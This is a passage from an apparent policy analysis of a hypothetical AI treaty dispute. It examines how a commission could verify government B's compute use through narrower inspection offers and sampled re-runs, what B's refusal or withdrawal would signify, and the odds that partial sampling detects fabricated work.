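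The commission's best move is to make B a narrower offer. Investigators from neutral countries could replace those on the list, or B could send the records of 30 randomly chosen periods, and the model needed to re-run them, to the jointly checked machines without admitting anyone to the hall. An honest government with secrets to protect has good reasons to refuse a visit but fewer reasons to refuse to send the records. If B turns down both offers, the commission publishes the offers and the refusals, A can reasonably become more suspicious, and B loses any benefits that depended on accepting.

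A should not be able to go further because of the refusal alone. Under MIRI's treaty draft, refusing a challenge inspection would be a violation, and the council could recommend protective actions in response. If lawfully refusing an optional inquiry could lead to a military strike, a hostile government could get a pretext for one just by making an allegation and waiting for its rival's predictable refusal.

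In the last version, B has accepted the commission but gives notice of withdrawal on day 20, sends the investigators home and disconnects the meter. The inquiry remains lawful because it began before the notice, and B has broken its promise of access for the next year. By then the investigators have re-run 12 samples, all of which matched. If B had invented 13 per cent of its customers' work, 12 samples would have had an 81 per cent chance of exposing it. The full inquiry would have had a 98 per cent chance, so the 12 matches are useful but much weaker evidence in B's favour.

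The meaning of B's withdrawal depends on when the investigators told B which samples they would test. If they gave B the whole list on day 7, B might have left because it knew that the thirteenth sample would fail. If they named each sample only on the morning of its test, B could not have known earlier that a bad one was next, but it could still have withdrawn within hours of finding out. The interim report should include the exact time of each request and of B's withdrawal. The commission could avoid the problem by moving all 30 samples and a copy of B's model to a neutral country on the first day, but B would then have to trust that country with one of its most valuable models, which few governments would do.

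A also has to consider what the hall's chips are running now that the meter is off. At 50 per cent utilisation, they need about 58 days for a new run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A could use that time to press B to reconnect the meter, which would reveal much less than readmitting the investigators.
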